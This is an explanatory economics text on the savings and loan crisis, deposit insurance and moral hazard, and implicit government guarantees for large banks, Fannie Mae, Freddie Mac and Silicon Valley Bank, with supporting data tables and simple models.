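Interest rates fell in late 1982 and 1983, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, so the officials who wanted to wait were partly right. But forbearance is much safer if the regulator stops a weak institution from growing or taking new risks while it recovers, and the Bank Board could not do this.

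The Federal Home Loan Bank Board's examiners had spent their careers checking that home lenders followed the rules. In 1984 they earned $24,775 on average, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts often hired the best of them away. They reported to Washington, but the regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned, had the power to act on their reports. Until 1987 examiners could not make a thrift set money aside promptly for loans that were likely to go bad. In September 1983 the Bank Board moved its southwestern office from Little Rock to Dallas, and examinations in the district fell by a third just as Texas thrifts were growing fastest.

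According to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, a 1978 law had given bank and thrift regulators wide powers to penalise misconduct, so a lack of legal authority was not the main obstacle to enforcement. But the Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers until 1984, and it avoided cases that a thrift might contest. It also could not act against a thrift that still looked solvent under the Board's own accounting rules.

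### How insolvent thrifts hurt sound ones

From the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, thrift assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as commercial banks' assets. The fastest growers were often small thrifts with new owners. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. When it failed in March 1984, large certificates of deposit made up more than 90 percent of its debts.

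Construction lending made such growth look profitable. In one FDIC example, a developer needs $1 million for two years. The thrift charges a 4 percent fee and 12 percent annual interest, but instead of collecting the $280,000 from the developer, it adds that amount to the loan and pays itself from the proceeds. The developer makes no payments out of pocket for two years, so the loan stays current however badly the project is going. The thrift reports healthy income throughout, and if it keeps making bigger loans, the new fees hide the old losses.

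Sound institutions had to compete with this. By 1987 strong banks and thrifts in Texas were paying what bankers called the Texas premium, at least half a percentage point more for deposits than they would have paid elsewhere. For the small bank with deposits of 95, the premium would cost almost 0.5 a year before tax. Small commercial banks had earned about 1.1 percent on assets in 1980, so the premium could take up to two-fifths of a bank's profit. The premium shrank as regulators dealt with the insolvent thrifts, and by the end of 1989 Texas banks paid only 0.08 points more than banks in the rest of the country.

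Competition from weak thrifts also led some banks to copy the thrifts' fees and lend to developers who put up little of their own money. Banks that did not copy them suffered too, because an office tower that should not have been built takes tenants from nearby buildings, including those these banks had financed. Competition normally shifts business from bad lenders to good ones, as it did after states lifted their branching bans. Here the insurer covered the losses of the worst lenders, so they took business from better ones.

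Akerlof and Romer modelled how a few reckless lenders could set off a property boom. In their model some developers know the true demand for buildings, while a share β judge it by the price of land. If reckless thrifts finance the purchase of X extra parcels, the price of land rises by

X / [(1 − β) × (b + e)]

where b and e measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. If nine developers in ten take their cue from prices, the rise is ten times as large as it would be if everyone were well informed. The honest developers who followed prices up then lose money when the truth comes out.

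Dallas fits this story fairly well. A fifth of the office space in Dallas and Fort Worth was empty in 1983, but builders completed about 20 million square feet in 1985, more than in any earlier year of the decade. The vacancy rate reached 32 percent in 1986. In Houston, where vacancies had risen just as far by 1983, construction fell from 29 million square feet that year to 3.5 million in 1985. Dallas was the centre of activity for the Texas thrifts, but it also depended far less on oil than Houston, which could explain part of its longer boom.

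### Runs in Ohio and Maryland

Some thrifts had no federal insurance. In 1980, state-sponsored funds in Maryland, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania insured 590 savings and loans with $12.2 billion in assets. Like the state systems of the 1920s, these funds were vulnerable because no government backed them.

In March 1985 a fraudulent bond dealer in Florida collapsed and left Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati with a loss of about $150 million, more than Ohio's deposit insurance fund held. Depositors began to run on other thrifts in the fund. Governor Richard Celeste closed about seventy of them, and most could reopen fully only after obtaining federal insurance or finding a buyer. In May, reports of trouble at Old Court Savings and Loan in Baltimore started runs in Maryland, whose fund covered about a hundred thrifts. Governor Harry Hughes limited withdrawals to $1,000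 a month per account. Some of Old Court's depositors waited years for their money, and its main owner went to prison for theft.

By the end of 1986 FSLIC was insolvent too, on a far larger scale, yet depositors did not run on the thrifts it insured. They evidently expected Congress to pay, although insolvent thrifts had to offer extra interest, which suggests some doubt. The runs in Ohio and Maryland caused hardship, but they forced both states to act within days. Federal insurance prevented that hardship but also removed the pressure to act, so insolvent thrifts could keep losing money for years.

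### The bill, and the commercial banks

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC (2000), adds up the cost of dealing with the 1,043 thrifts that failed from 1986 to 1995. FSLIC handled the first 296, and a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, handled the other 747.

| | Assets of failed thrifts | Total cost | Paid by taxpayers | Paid by the thrift industry |
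|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSLIC failures | $125 billion | $63.0 billion | $41.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Resolution Trust Corporation failures | $394 billion | $82.7 billion | $75.6 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Tax breaks for buyers and extra borrowing costs | | $7.3 billion | $7.3 billion | |
| Total (rounded) | $519 billion | $152.9 billion | $123.8 billion | $29.1 billion |

The thrift failures that FSLIC handled cost about $50 for every $100 of assets, compared with $21 for later failures. One reason may be that the worst thrifts failed first. FSLIC was also short of cash, so it paid buyers with promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks. The FDIC judged that this made FSLIC's deals more expensive.

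Some published estimates of the cost reached $500 billion. Many of the highest included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave this interest out, just as the price of a $100,000 house excludes mortgage interest, even if the payments over thirty years total more than $300,000.

Commercial banks also had a wave of failures at the same time. *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*, the summary of the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, counts 1,617 banks that failed or received FDIC help from 1980 to 1994. They made up 9.1 percent of banks open at the end of 1979 or founded later, compared with 0.3 percent in the previous fifteen years. The failed banks had assets of $317 billion and cost the FDIC roughly $36 billion, or $11 for every $100 of assets. About a third of all thrifts failed, at a cost of $29 for every $100 of assets.

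The bank failures followed regional booms. Farm banks failed after crop and land prices fell in the early 1980s, southwestern banks after oil prices fell, and banks in the Northeast and California after property slumps around 1990. The FDIC ranked state recessions by how fast each state's economy had grown, relative to the national economy, in the five years before the recession.

| State's yearly growth before its recession, compared with the nation | Average share of banks that failed in the recession and the next two years |
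|---|---|
| 2.8 points faster | 14.4% |
| 0.7 points faster | 7.3% |
| 0.5 points slower | 1.1% |
| 2.1 points slower | 1.3% |

Recessions harmed banks mainly where the banks had lent heavily during a boom. Three years before the regional recessions, the banks that later failed typically had capital of about 7 or 8 percent of assets, only slightly less than most of the survivors. The bigger difference was that they had lent out a larger share of their assets.

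Texas had 599 of the failures, which amounted to 29 percent of its banks. It had an oil boom, a property boom, many new banks and a ban on branching. The ban inflated the count, since Texas holding companies owned separate banks that would have been branches elsewhere. The ban alone cannot have caused a wave of failures, because Montana and North Dakota also banned branching and had fewer failures than average.

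### Interest rates, gambling and looting

High interest rates made many thrifts insolvent by 1982, but they do not explain why the final cost was so large. Mutual savings banks, found mostly in the Northeast, also held long-term mortgages and were hurt by the same rates, but the FDIC insured them. It closed or merged the worst and restricted the others until rates fell. From 1981 to 1986 it spent about $7 billion on them. Savings banks had a quarter of the assets of savings and loans, so at the same cost per dollar of assets, the savings and loan crisis would have cost about $28 billion. That is close to the $25 billion estimate for closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983.

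The economist Edward Kane blamed moral hazard for much of the rest. In *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989), he described insolvent thrifts as "zombies" that could keep operating only because the government guaranteed their deposits. Their owners had a strong incentive to take large risks in the hope of becoming solvent again. The growth of weak thrifts supports Kane's view, as does research by Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, who found that thrifts with less capital and riskier assets paid higher interest even on fully insured deposits. Those depositors faced no loss, so the thrifts were probably offering the extra interest to attract money for risky investments.

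Deposit insurance alone cannot explain the losses, however, because insured thrifts rarely failed before 1980. They then had more capital, valuable charters, and few legal ways to take risks. The changes of 1980 to 1982 removed all of these restraints while hundreds of thrifts were insolvent.

Akerlof and Romer concluded that some owners were looting their thrifts rather than gambling with them. They defined looting as driving a company into bankruptcy for profit. An owner who is gambling wants the bet to pay off, so he checks the borrower and keeps proper records. Many failed thrifts had not even made borrowers fill out an application.

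Akerlof and Romer's model of looting compares V, what a thrift is worth if its owner runs it well, with M, the most the owner can take out before it fails. If M is greater than V, the owner gains more by taking M and leaving the debts to the insurer. Suppose a thrift is worth $3 million, but the accounting rules would let its owner pay himself $6 million out of this year's reported profits. To report profits that large, he may have to make loans that will eventually lose $40 million, but he makes them anyway because the insurer bears the loss. Unlike gambling for resurrection, which needs at least a small chance of success, looting is profitable for the owner even if the thrift is certain to fail.

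At Empire, developers and owners sold land back and forth at rising prices so that a friendly appraiser could cite those prices as the land's value. The thrift then lent against the inflated figure, and eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought in new borrowers with clean financial statements. Akerlof and Romer also listed the thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud, and found that dealing with those thrifts had cost at least $54 billion.

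That is about a third of the total, but it includes all losses at thrifts where someone may have committed fraud, whether or not fraud caused them. Robert Hall, who discussed their work when it was presented, pointed out that they documented false income much better than money leaving the thrifts. They did not say what Empire's owners had gained. Hall argued that careless bankers in a lending frenzy could have done the same damage, and that the savings banks' better record shows only that tight supervision works against carelessness as well as theft. There is strong evidence that some owners looted their thrifts, but it is uncertain how much of the total cost they caused.

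### Who owned the thrifts

Comparing forms of ownership gives a better test of why savings and loans failed. In 1980 four-fifths of those with federal insurance were mutuals, which legally belong to their depositors, and the rest had shareholders. Managers of a mutual gain little from a risky loan that succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails, while a controlling shareholder can collect the profits. If interest rates or bad luck were the only causes, ownership should not have mattered much.

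Benjamin Esty found that 26.8 percent of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals. Akerlof and Romer estimated that the crisis would have cost just under $60 billion if every thrift had behaved like a mutual, compared with an actual cost of about $140 billion (both in 1993 dollars). But stock thrifts were especially common in California and Texas, where lending rules were loose and property booms were large, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

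Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, went further by following thrifts that changed from mutual to stock ownership. After they converted, they held more risky assets and their profits varied more. Comparing the same thrifts before and after conversion removes the effect of lasting differences between thrifts, but a thrift might convert because its managers had already decided to take more risk and needed new capital to do it.

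Esty's companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), compared two thrifts that were much alike before 1983. One stayed mutual, while the other became a stock company and only then adopted a riskier strategy. That strategy ruined it, but it still made large payments to its controlling shareholders. Two thrifts prove little about an industry, but those payments are the sort of evidence Hall had found missing. Savings banks in the Northeast followed a similar path. Of those that had converted to stock ownership in the middle and late 1980s and were still open at the end of 1989, 21 percent failed in the next five years.

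In *An Ecology of Agency Arrangements* (1992), the sociologists Hayagreeva Rao and Eric Neilsen compared the mortality of mutual and stock savings and loans from 1960 to 1987, treating them as two populations with different ways of controlling managers. Twenty of those years came before deregulation, when owners had few chances to exploit deposit insurance, so the comparison can help separate the effects of ownership from those of the 1980s rules. It also has to account for mergers, since many thrifts disappeared without officially failing. From 1980 to 1982, 118 thrifts failed, and supervisors arranged mergers for another 259 that the FDIC describes as technical failures.

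### Delay, and the law of 1989

Political delay gave the gamblers and looters more time. From 1984 the Bank Board tried to restrain the fastest-growing thrifts, but the industry, the administration and important members of Congress fought it. The industry also resisted attempts in 1986 and 1987 to refill the insurance fund at healthy thrifts' expense. In August 1987 Congress let FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any year. The fund was already insolvent by $6.3 billion, and nearly 700 thrifts had no real capital. Neither party emphasized the crisis in the 1988 presidential campaign, since both had helped to cause it.

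Akerlof and Romer report that the industry's lobbyists wanted to postpone action until the losses were too large for healthy thrifts to cover, so that taxpayers would pay instead. Thomas Romer and Barry Weingast (1991) also looked for political causes in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*. Kane argued that officials faced a moral hazard of their own, because each could hide the losses and leave them to a successor.

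Closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983 would have cost $25 billion, or about $54 billion in 1993 money with interest at the Treasury's short-term borrowing rate. The actual cost in the same money was about $140 billion, so delay, together with what thrifts did in the meantime, probably accounted for more than half of it. That added cost can't be divided neatly among gambling, looting, incompetence and the fall in property prices. All of them did more damage because insolvent thrifts stayed open, and a regulator with enough money and independence could have closed those thrifts or stopped them from growing. Delay therefore seems to have been the most important cause of the final cost, though far fewer thrifts would have needed closing if interest rates had not risen.

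President George H. W. Bush proposed a clean-up within weeks of taking office. In August 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which committed taxpayers' money for the first time. The law abolished the Bank Board and FSLIC and moved thrift insurance to the FDIC. It also created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close failed thrifts and sell their assets, with $50 billion to cover losses. This was too little, because thrifts had greatly understated their losses in their accounts. By June 1991 the official estimate of the agency's losses had risen to between $100 billion and $160 billion, and Congress had to approve more money three times. The agency eventually used $91 billion. By the end of 1995 the country had 1,645 federally insured thrifts, about half as many as ten years earlier.

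The law also raised capital standards and gave thrifts five years to stop counting the goodwill from rescue mergers as capital. Some thrifts that had bought insolvent ones at the Bank Board's urging became undercapitalised, and regulators closed many of them. Buyers sued, saying that the government had broken its promise to let them count the goodwill, and in 1996 the Supreme Court agreed. By July 2000 buyers had filed 141 such suits. In 2001 an appeals court set aside the largest award, $909 million to Glendale Federal Bank of California, and more than a hundred similar cases were still undecided (Citron 2001, *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis*).

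## Unwritten guarantees: large banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In 1986 the thrifts' insurance fund was insolvent, but depositors stayed because they expected Congress to pay. Lenders to large financial companies have often relied on the same expectation without any insurance. Economists call such expected support an implicit guarantee. No law creates it, and officials often deny that it exists.

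### Why lenders doubt a refusal to rescue

Suppose the failure of a large bank would cost the public 40, and a rescue would cost 20. If creditors are certain the government won't rescue the bank, they watch it closely, and it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If they expect a rescue, they lend more carelessly, and the chance rises to 3 percent.

| | Yearly chance of failure | Public cost of a failure | Average cost per year |
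|---|---|---|---|
| Government certain to stand aside | 1% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Government expected to rescue | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |

Refusing to rescue the bank is the better policy over many years. But once the bank is failing, a rescue saves 20, and the officials in charge will probably choose it. Creditors can predict this, so a promise never to rescue the bank does little to change how they lend.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, but if people build there anyway, it will want to protect them. The problem is smaller for small banks, because a government can let one fail with little harm to anyone else.

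### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois of Chicago was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. Illinois restricted branching, so the bank had few household customers and borrowed mostly from companies and other banks, many of them abroad. Insurance covered only about a tenth of its deposits. Continental had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982.

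In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy started a run by foreign lenders. Within days the FDIC promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, whatever the size of their claims. It later took over many of the bad loans and received 80 percent of the company. Shareholders lost nearly everything and the top managers lost their jobs, but lenders lost nothing.

Officials said they feared a chain of failures. Nearly 2,300 banks had money in Continental, and about 180 of them had more than half of their capital there. But congressional staff later estimated that none of those banks would have become insolvent if Continental's creditors had lost 10 percent of their claims, and that 27 would have if the loss had been 60 percent. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, less than 3 percent of Continental's assets, so the danger from direct losses was probably smaller than officials feared,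 though a run on other large banks was harder to rule out.

That September, Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress that regulators would not let the largest banks fail in the same way as small ones. A congressman replied that the country had a new kind of bank, the "too big to fail" bank. To measure how share prices reacted, O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, estimated how much each bank's shares would normally have moved with the market that day and attributed the rest to the news. Shares of the protected banks rose by about 1.3 percent more than expected, while shares of other banks fell slightly.

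The gain is modest, perhaps because Continental's rescue had already led investors to expect help for other large banks. The evidence also comes from only one event and about a dozen banks. O'Hara and Shaw found that investors responded to the policy as the *Wall Street Journal* had described it, rather than the one Conover had intended. A guarantee that exists only as an expectation can therefore cover firms that officials never meant to protect.

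### Measuring what a guarantee is worth

Lenders who expect a rescue accept lower interest. The extra interest a company pays over a safe government bond is its spread, and a rough formula for it is

spread ≈ chance of insolvency × chance of no rescue × share of the debt lost without a rescue

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent in a year, and its lenders would then lose 60 percent without a rescue. If they think a rescue is impossible, they need a spread of 1.2 points to cover their expected loss. If they think it 75 percent likely, they need only 0.3 points. On $500 billion of uninsured debt, the difference is worth $4.5 billion a year. (Real spreads also include payment for bearing uncertainty and for the difficulty of selling a bond.)

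Nobody can observe what the same bank would pay without the guarantee, so researchers estimate it in several ways:

- They compare large banks' bond spreads with those of smaller banks that seem equally risky. But large banks' bonds are easier to sell, which lowers their spreads even without a guarantee.
- Credit rating agencies have published two ratings for many banks, with and without expected government support. Researchers can look up how much interest usually differs between the two, but this assumes that the agencies judge the chance of a rescue correctly.
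- Option prices show what investors pay for protection against a fall in share prices. Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh found that during the 2008 crisis, protection against a fall in bank shares as a group was unusually cheap compared with protection against a fall in each bank's shares. Investors seemed to expect the government to prevent a collapse of the whole industry but not of every bank in it.

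The estimated value of the guarantee also depends on which debts are counted. In 2013 Bloomberg's editors multiplied an estimated borrowing advantage of 0.8 percentage points by all the liabilities of the ten largest American banks and got $83 billion a year. Those liabilities included insured deposits, which would have been cheap even without an unwritten guarantee.

The result also depends on the year. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, ran 42 statistical models of bond spreads. Large banks had a borrowing advantage in all of them during the financial crisis, but a disadvantage in more than half by 2013. When the auditors assumed that default risk was as high as in 2008, large banks again had an advantage in most models. A guarantee is worth little when failure seems unlikely, so a small advantage in a calm year does not prove that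 creditors have stopped expecting rescues. The option model of deposit insurance also implies this. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* reviewed many such estimates and concluded that every one had potential weaknesses.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, dealt with the change in risk more directly. They asked what the largest American banks paid to borrow before and after the crisis at the same estimated risk of insolvency. After the crisis, the cost was about 170 percent higher, or 2.7 times as much. In the rough formula, the chance of no rescue must then have become 2.7 times as large, if lenders' losses without a rescue had not changed. This fixes the change in expectations but not their level:

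| Assumed chance of a rescue before the crisis | Implied chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 65% | 6% |

The full model is more elaborate but has the same difficulty with levels. It also has to distinguish a fall in investors' expectations of a rescue from a general rise in the return they demand for bearing risk. According to the Australian National University, the data run from 2001 to 2022, so they end just before the rescues of 2023.

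There are good reasons to think expectations did change. The government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008, and later laws gave it better ways to impose losses on a large bank's creditors. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, cites the study as evidence that people no longer see its members as too big to fail, though its members gain if Congress believes this. But even a much smaller guarantee can be valuable in a crisis, and the estimates in the table don't rule out a large one.

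### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 as a federal agency to buy home loans, so that lenders would have money to make new ones. In 1968 it turned Fannie Mae into a company with private shareholders, which removed its debts from the federal budget. It founded Freddie Mac in 1970 to do similar work for thrifts. The two companies kept some of the mortgages they bought, funding them with borrowed money, and bundled others into securities. They guaranteed payments to investors in those securities if homeowners defaulted.

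The law required the companies to state that the government did not guarantee their debt. Yet it also exempted them from state and local income tax, let the president appoint some of their directors and allowed the Treasury to lend each company $2.25 billion. Banks could hold their bonds in unlimited amounts. Investors concluded that a government that treated the companies so much like public agencies would not let them default. In 2003 Barney Frank, a senior Democratic congressman, said there was not even a "wink-and-nod guarantee", but investors kept lending cheaply. (Officials have since issued similar denials about AI companies.)

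Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed at interest rates about 0.4 percentage points lower than similar private firms did. On the roughly $1.5 trillion of mortgages and securities they held, that saved them $6 billion a year. He also estimated that they lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points, so shareholders kept much of the benefit.

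The companies also had low capital requirements of 2.5 percent against mortgages they owned and 0.45 percent against those they only guaranteed. The table shows how much capital the rules of the time required for every $100 of ordinary home loans.

| Who held the loans | Required capital |
|---|---|
| A bank, as loans | $4.00 |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, as loans | $2.50 |
| A bank, as securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | $2.05 |

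In the last case, the bank needed $1.60 of capital and the guarantor $0.45. A bank could therefore halve the total capital behind its mortgages by exchanging them with Fannie Mae for securities backed by the same mortgages.

Few people thought this was dangerous. In 2002 Fannie Mae published a paper in which Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag estimated that the chance of a shock severe enough to exhaust the required capital was less than one in 500,000. They based the estimate on past interest rates and house prices, and US house prices had not had a large nationwide fall since the Depression.

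By the middle of 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, nearly half of the national total. They had about $84 billion of capital, so a loss of less than 2 percent on those mortgages would exhaust it. House prices had been falling for two years. In July Congress authorised the Treasury to support the companies, and on 7 September their regulator took control of both. The Treasury promised to put in enough money to keep them solvent, at first up to $100 billion each. Common shareholders lost almost everything, but bondholders received every payment.

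Those bondholders included owners of subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt in a bankruptcy. The companies had issued it partly to create market discipline, since its buyers were supposed to worry about losses first. The government protected these buyers too. Letting the companies default would have hurt thousands of banks and many foreign central banks, and cut off most new mortgages when the housing market was already collapsing.

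The Treasury had put about $187 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by 2012 and had received more than $300 billion in dividends by 2019. The guarantee still had a cost, because for decades taxpayers had carried the risk of a much worse outcome without charging for it.

The guarantee clearly let the companies grow very large on little capital, but it is harder to say how far it changed their behaviour in other ways. Their loans defaulted less often than those behind the mortgage securities that Wall Street firms sold on their own, so the companies were not the main source of the worst lending. But from about 2005, as they lost business to those firms, they accepted more loans to borrowers who had not fully documented their income. Such loans made up roughly a tenth of Fannie Mae's business and caused nearly half of its credit losses in 2008. Competition, pressure from shareholders and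 federal targets for lending to poorer households all encouraged riskier lending, though researchers still disagree about the role of the targets. Because the companies' own lenders expected a government rescue, they gave the companies little reason to avoid these risks.

### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Bond prices can show that lenders expect a rescue, but not whether borrowers then take more risk. Germany provided a better test of this when it ended a guarantee for its local savings banks. Towns and districts owned these banks and were legally obliged to cover their debts. Private banks challenged this as unfair state aid, and in July 2001 Germany agreed with the European Commission to end the guarantee in 2005. The guarantee was written in law, unlike the backing that investors expected for Fannie Mae, but it ended for reasons that had little to do with how risky any one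 savings bank was.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, used data from the German Savings Banks Association for 1996 to 2006, which linked the banks to the firms that borrowed from them. They measured each firm's safety by its Z-score, which combines figures from its accounts into an estimate of how far it is from bankruptcy. In the 2010 version of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, they report these changes after the decision:

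| | Change |
|---|---|
| Average borrower's Z-score (higher is safer) | +7.5% |
| Average size of loan | −17.2% |
| Interest rate paid by remaining borrowers | +0.46 points |

The savings banks had stopped lending to their riskiest customers. They charged their remaining borrowers more, although those borrowers were safer than before, probably because the banks' own funding had become more expensive. They also relied less on debt from lenders who react to risk. Gropp and colleagues found none of these effects at German banks that had never had the guarantee, so the weak German economy of those years is unlikely to explain them. A drawback of the safer lending is that some of the firms that lost credit may have had good projects.

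Germany's Landesbanken, large regional banks owned by states and savings banks, lost the same guarantee but behaved differently. For four years after the guarantee's end was announced, they could still sell guaranteed bonds. In a study of this period that Christa Hainz presented at ZEW, a German research institute, she, Markus Fischer, Jörg Rocholl and Sascha Steffen found that the Landesbanken began lending to riskier borrowers after 2001. The change was greatest at banks whose future profits depended most on the guarantee.

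This fits the theory of charter value. The Landesbanken knew that their cheap funding would end, so they had less future profit to protect, and in the meantime they could still borrow as if they were safe. Several needed rescues after 2007. The savings banks, by contrast, had local customers and could survive without the guarantee. Ending a guarantee can therefore make a firm more careful, but giving years of notice to a firm that depends on the guarantee can make it less careful.

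### American banks that received aid in 2008

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and eventually put money into more than 700 firms. Comparing aided banks with all other banks can mislead, because stronger banks may not have wanted help. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) therefore collected data on which banks had applied, and compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones.

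After receiving aid, banks made riskier loans and moved money into riskier securities, mostly within categories that regulators treated alike. Under the rules of the time, a bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of most home loans, whether the borrower owed twice or five times a year's income. A bank could earn more interest by replacing less indebted borrowers with more indebted ones, without changing its capital ratio. *Bailed out banks issued riskier loans* (2011) suggests that this is why aided banks changed whom they lent to rather than how much they lent.

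The government's money had meanwhile raised the aided banks' capital ratios, so the banks looked safer to regulators. Their average beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the stock market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, according to slides for *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*. Bank shares in general were unusually volatile then, so the comparison with rejected applicants is better evidence than the rise in beta. Risk also increased more at aided banks with weaker boards.

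The Treasury chose which banks to aid and rejected some because they were too weak. A weak bank without aid may have had to cut its risks to survive, which would make the aided banks look reckless by comparison. Aided banks also owed the Treasury dividends and faced political pressure to lend. Lamont Black and Lieu Hazelwood found that large aided banks made riskier business loans while small ones made safer ones. Large banks had more reason to expect another rescue, which could explain this difference.

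Duchin and Sosyura left out the first nine recipients, which were all very large and did not apply in the usual way. Esade's *Risky business* describes a later study by Del Viva and colleagues covering 1980 to 2014. The study found that after rescues, bank shares behaved more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain, as moral hazard would predict.

### Firms that fail together

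Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argue in *Too Many to Fail* (2007) that even a small bank can expect a rescue if many others will fail at the same time. When one bank fails, a healthy rival can buy it without government help. When most banks fail together, nobody has the money to buy them all, and selling them to outsiders who know little about banking would waste much of their value. The government then prefers to rescue some of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as one another.

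Suppose two banks each lend to a single industry that has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in any year. If only one bank fails, the other buys it cheaply and gains 5. If both fail, the government rescues them, and the owners of each keep a bank worth 20.

| | The banks lend to different industries | The banks lend to the same industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that both fail | 1% | 10% |
| Expected gain from buying the failed rival | 0.45 | 0 |
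| Expected gain from being rescued | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Total for each bank's owners | 0.65 | 2.00 |

Each bank is as likely to fail in either case, so a supervisor who examines them one at a time would see no difference. But a failure of both is ten times as likely if they lend to the same industry. Without the rescue, their owners would do better to lend to different industries, because each could then profit from the other's failure. In this example, copying pays whenever

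what a rescue leaves the owners > what they would gain by buying a failed rival

The government can make banks prefer not to copy one another by taking most of a rescued bank's shares, which reduces the gain from being rescued, or by helping healthy banks to buy failed ones, which increases the gain from surviving. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, small banks have a stronger reason than large ones to copy others, because a small bank that fails alone would not be rescued.

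Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç's study of large banks in 21 emerging economies is good evidence that governments are less likely to close a failing bank when other banks are weak. It is much harder to show that banks copy one another in the hope of a rescue, because banks also make similar loans when they see the same opportunities. The farm banks did this before 1920, without any prospect of federal help.

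### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Technology companies and their investors kept large sums there, and about 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the market value of the bonds it was allowed to carry at cost fell by an amount nearly equal to its capital. The bank disclosed this loss in its annual report but did not have to deduct it from its capital.

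On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. They asked for about $100 billion more the following morning, and regulators closed the bank that morning. Signature Bank of New York failed two days later. Both banks had depended on customers who talked to one another and could move money by phone.

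A 1991 law was meant to make uninsured creditors bear losses more often by requiring the FDIC to deal with failed banks in the way that cost its fund least. But it let officials protect all uninsured creditors if losses would endanger the wider economy, an exception that the Minneapolis Fed's *Fixing FDICIA* had criticised as too broad. On 12 March, officials used the exception and promised to repay all depositors at both banks. They did not protect shareholders or bondholders.

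Neither bank was among those usually called too big to fail, but officials feared that depositors would flee dozens of similar banks, as in Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument. When a senator from Oklahoma asked whether small banks in his state would get the same treatment, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen replied that it would depend on whether a failure threatened the whole system. In October 2024 a small bank in Lindsay, Oklahoma, failed, and the FDIC at first gave depositors only half of their uninsured money.

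Depositors drew the obvious conclusion. A bank executive later told lawmakers that deposits had moved from smaller banks to larger ones in 2023 rather than leaving the banking system, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Chiefs Push Lawmakers on Deposit Backstop in Wake of SVB*. The FDIC recovered the cost of protecting uninsured depositors from other banks. Its special charge was to raise about $16.7 billion from some 110 banking organisations, according to ICBA's *Regulatory Update* (2026). (ICBA, the Independent Community Bankers of America, represents small banks.)

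### Proposals to raise the insurance limit

Smaller banks now want more deposit insurance to match the unwritten protection they believe large banks have. Mueller (2026), in *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports them and has blamed large banks' "perceived government guarantee" for unfair competition. The main bill, from Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks, applies to accounts that pay no interest, which businesses use for wages and bills. Its proposed limit fell from $20 million to $10 million, and the March 2026 version would let the FDIC set it between $250,000 and $5 million.

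The *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026), the companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would exclude the largest American banks and branches of foreign banks from the extra cover. Once the FDIC had set the limit, only Congress could change it. For ten years, banks with assets of $10 billion or less would pay no extra premiums to fund the extra cover.

A $5 million insurance limit would protect many payrolls, but it would not by itself have stopped the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's ten largest deposit accounts held $13.3 billion, an average of $1.3 billion each.

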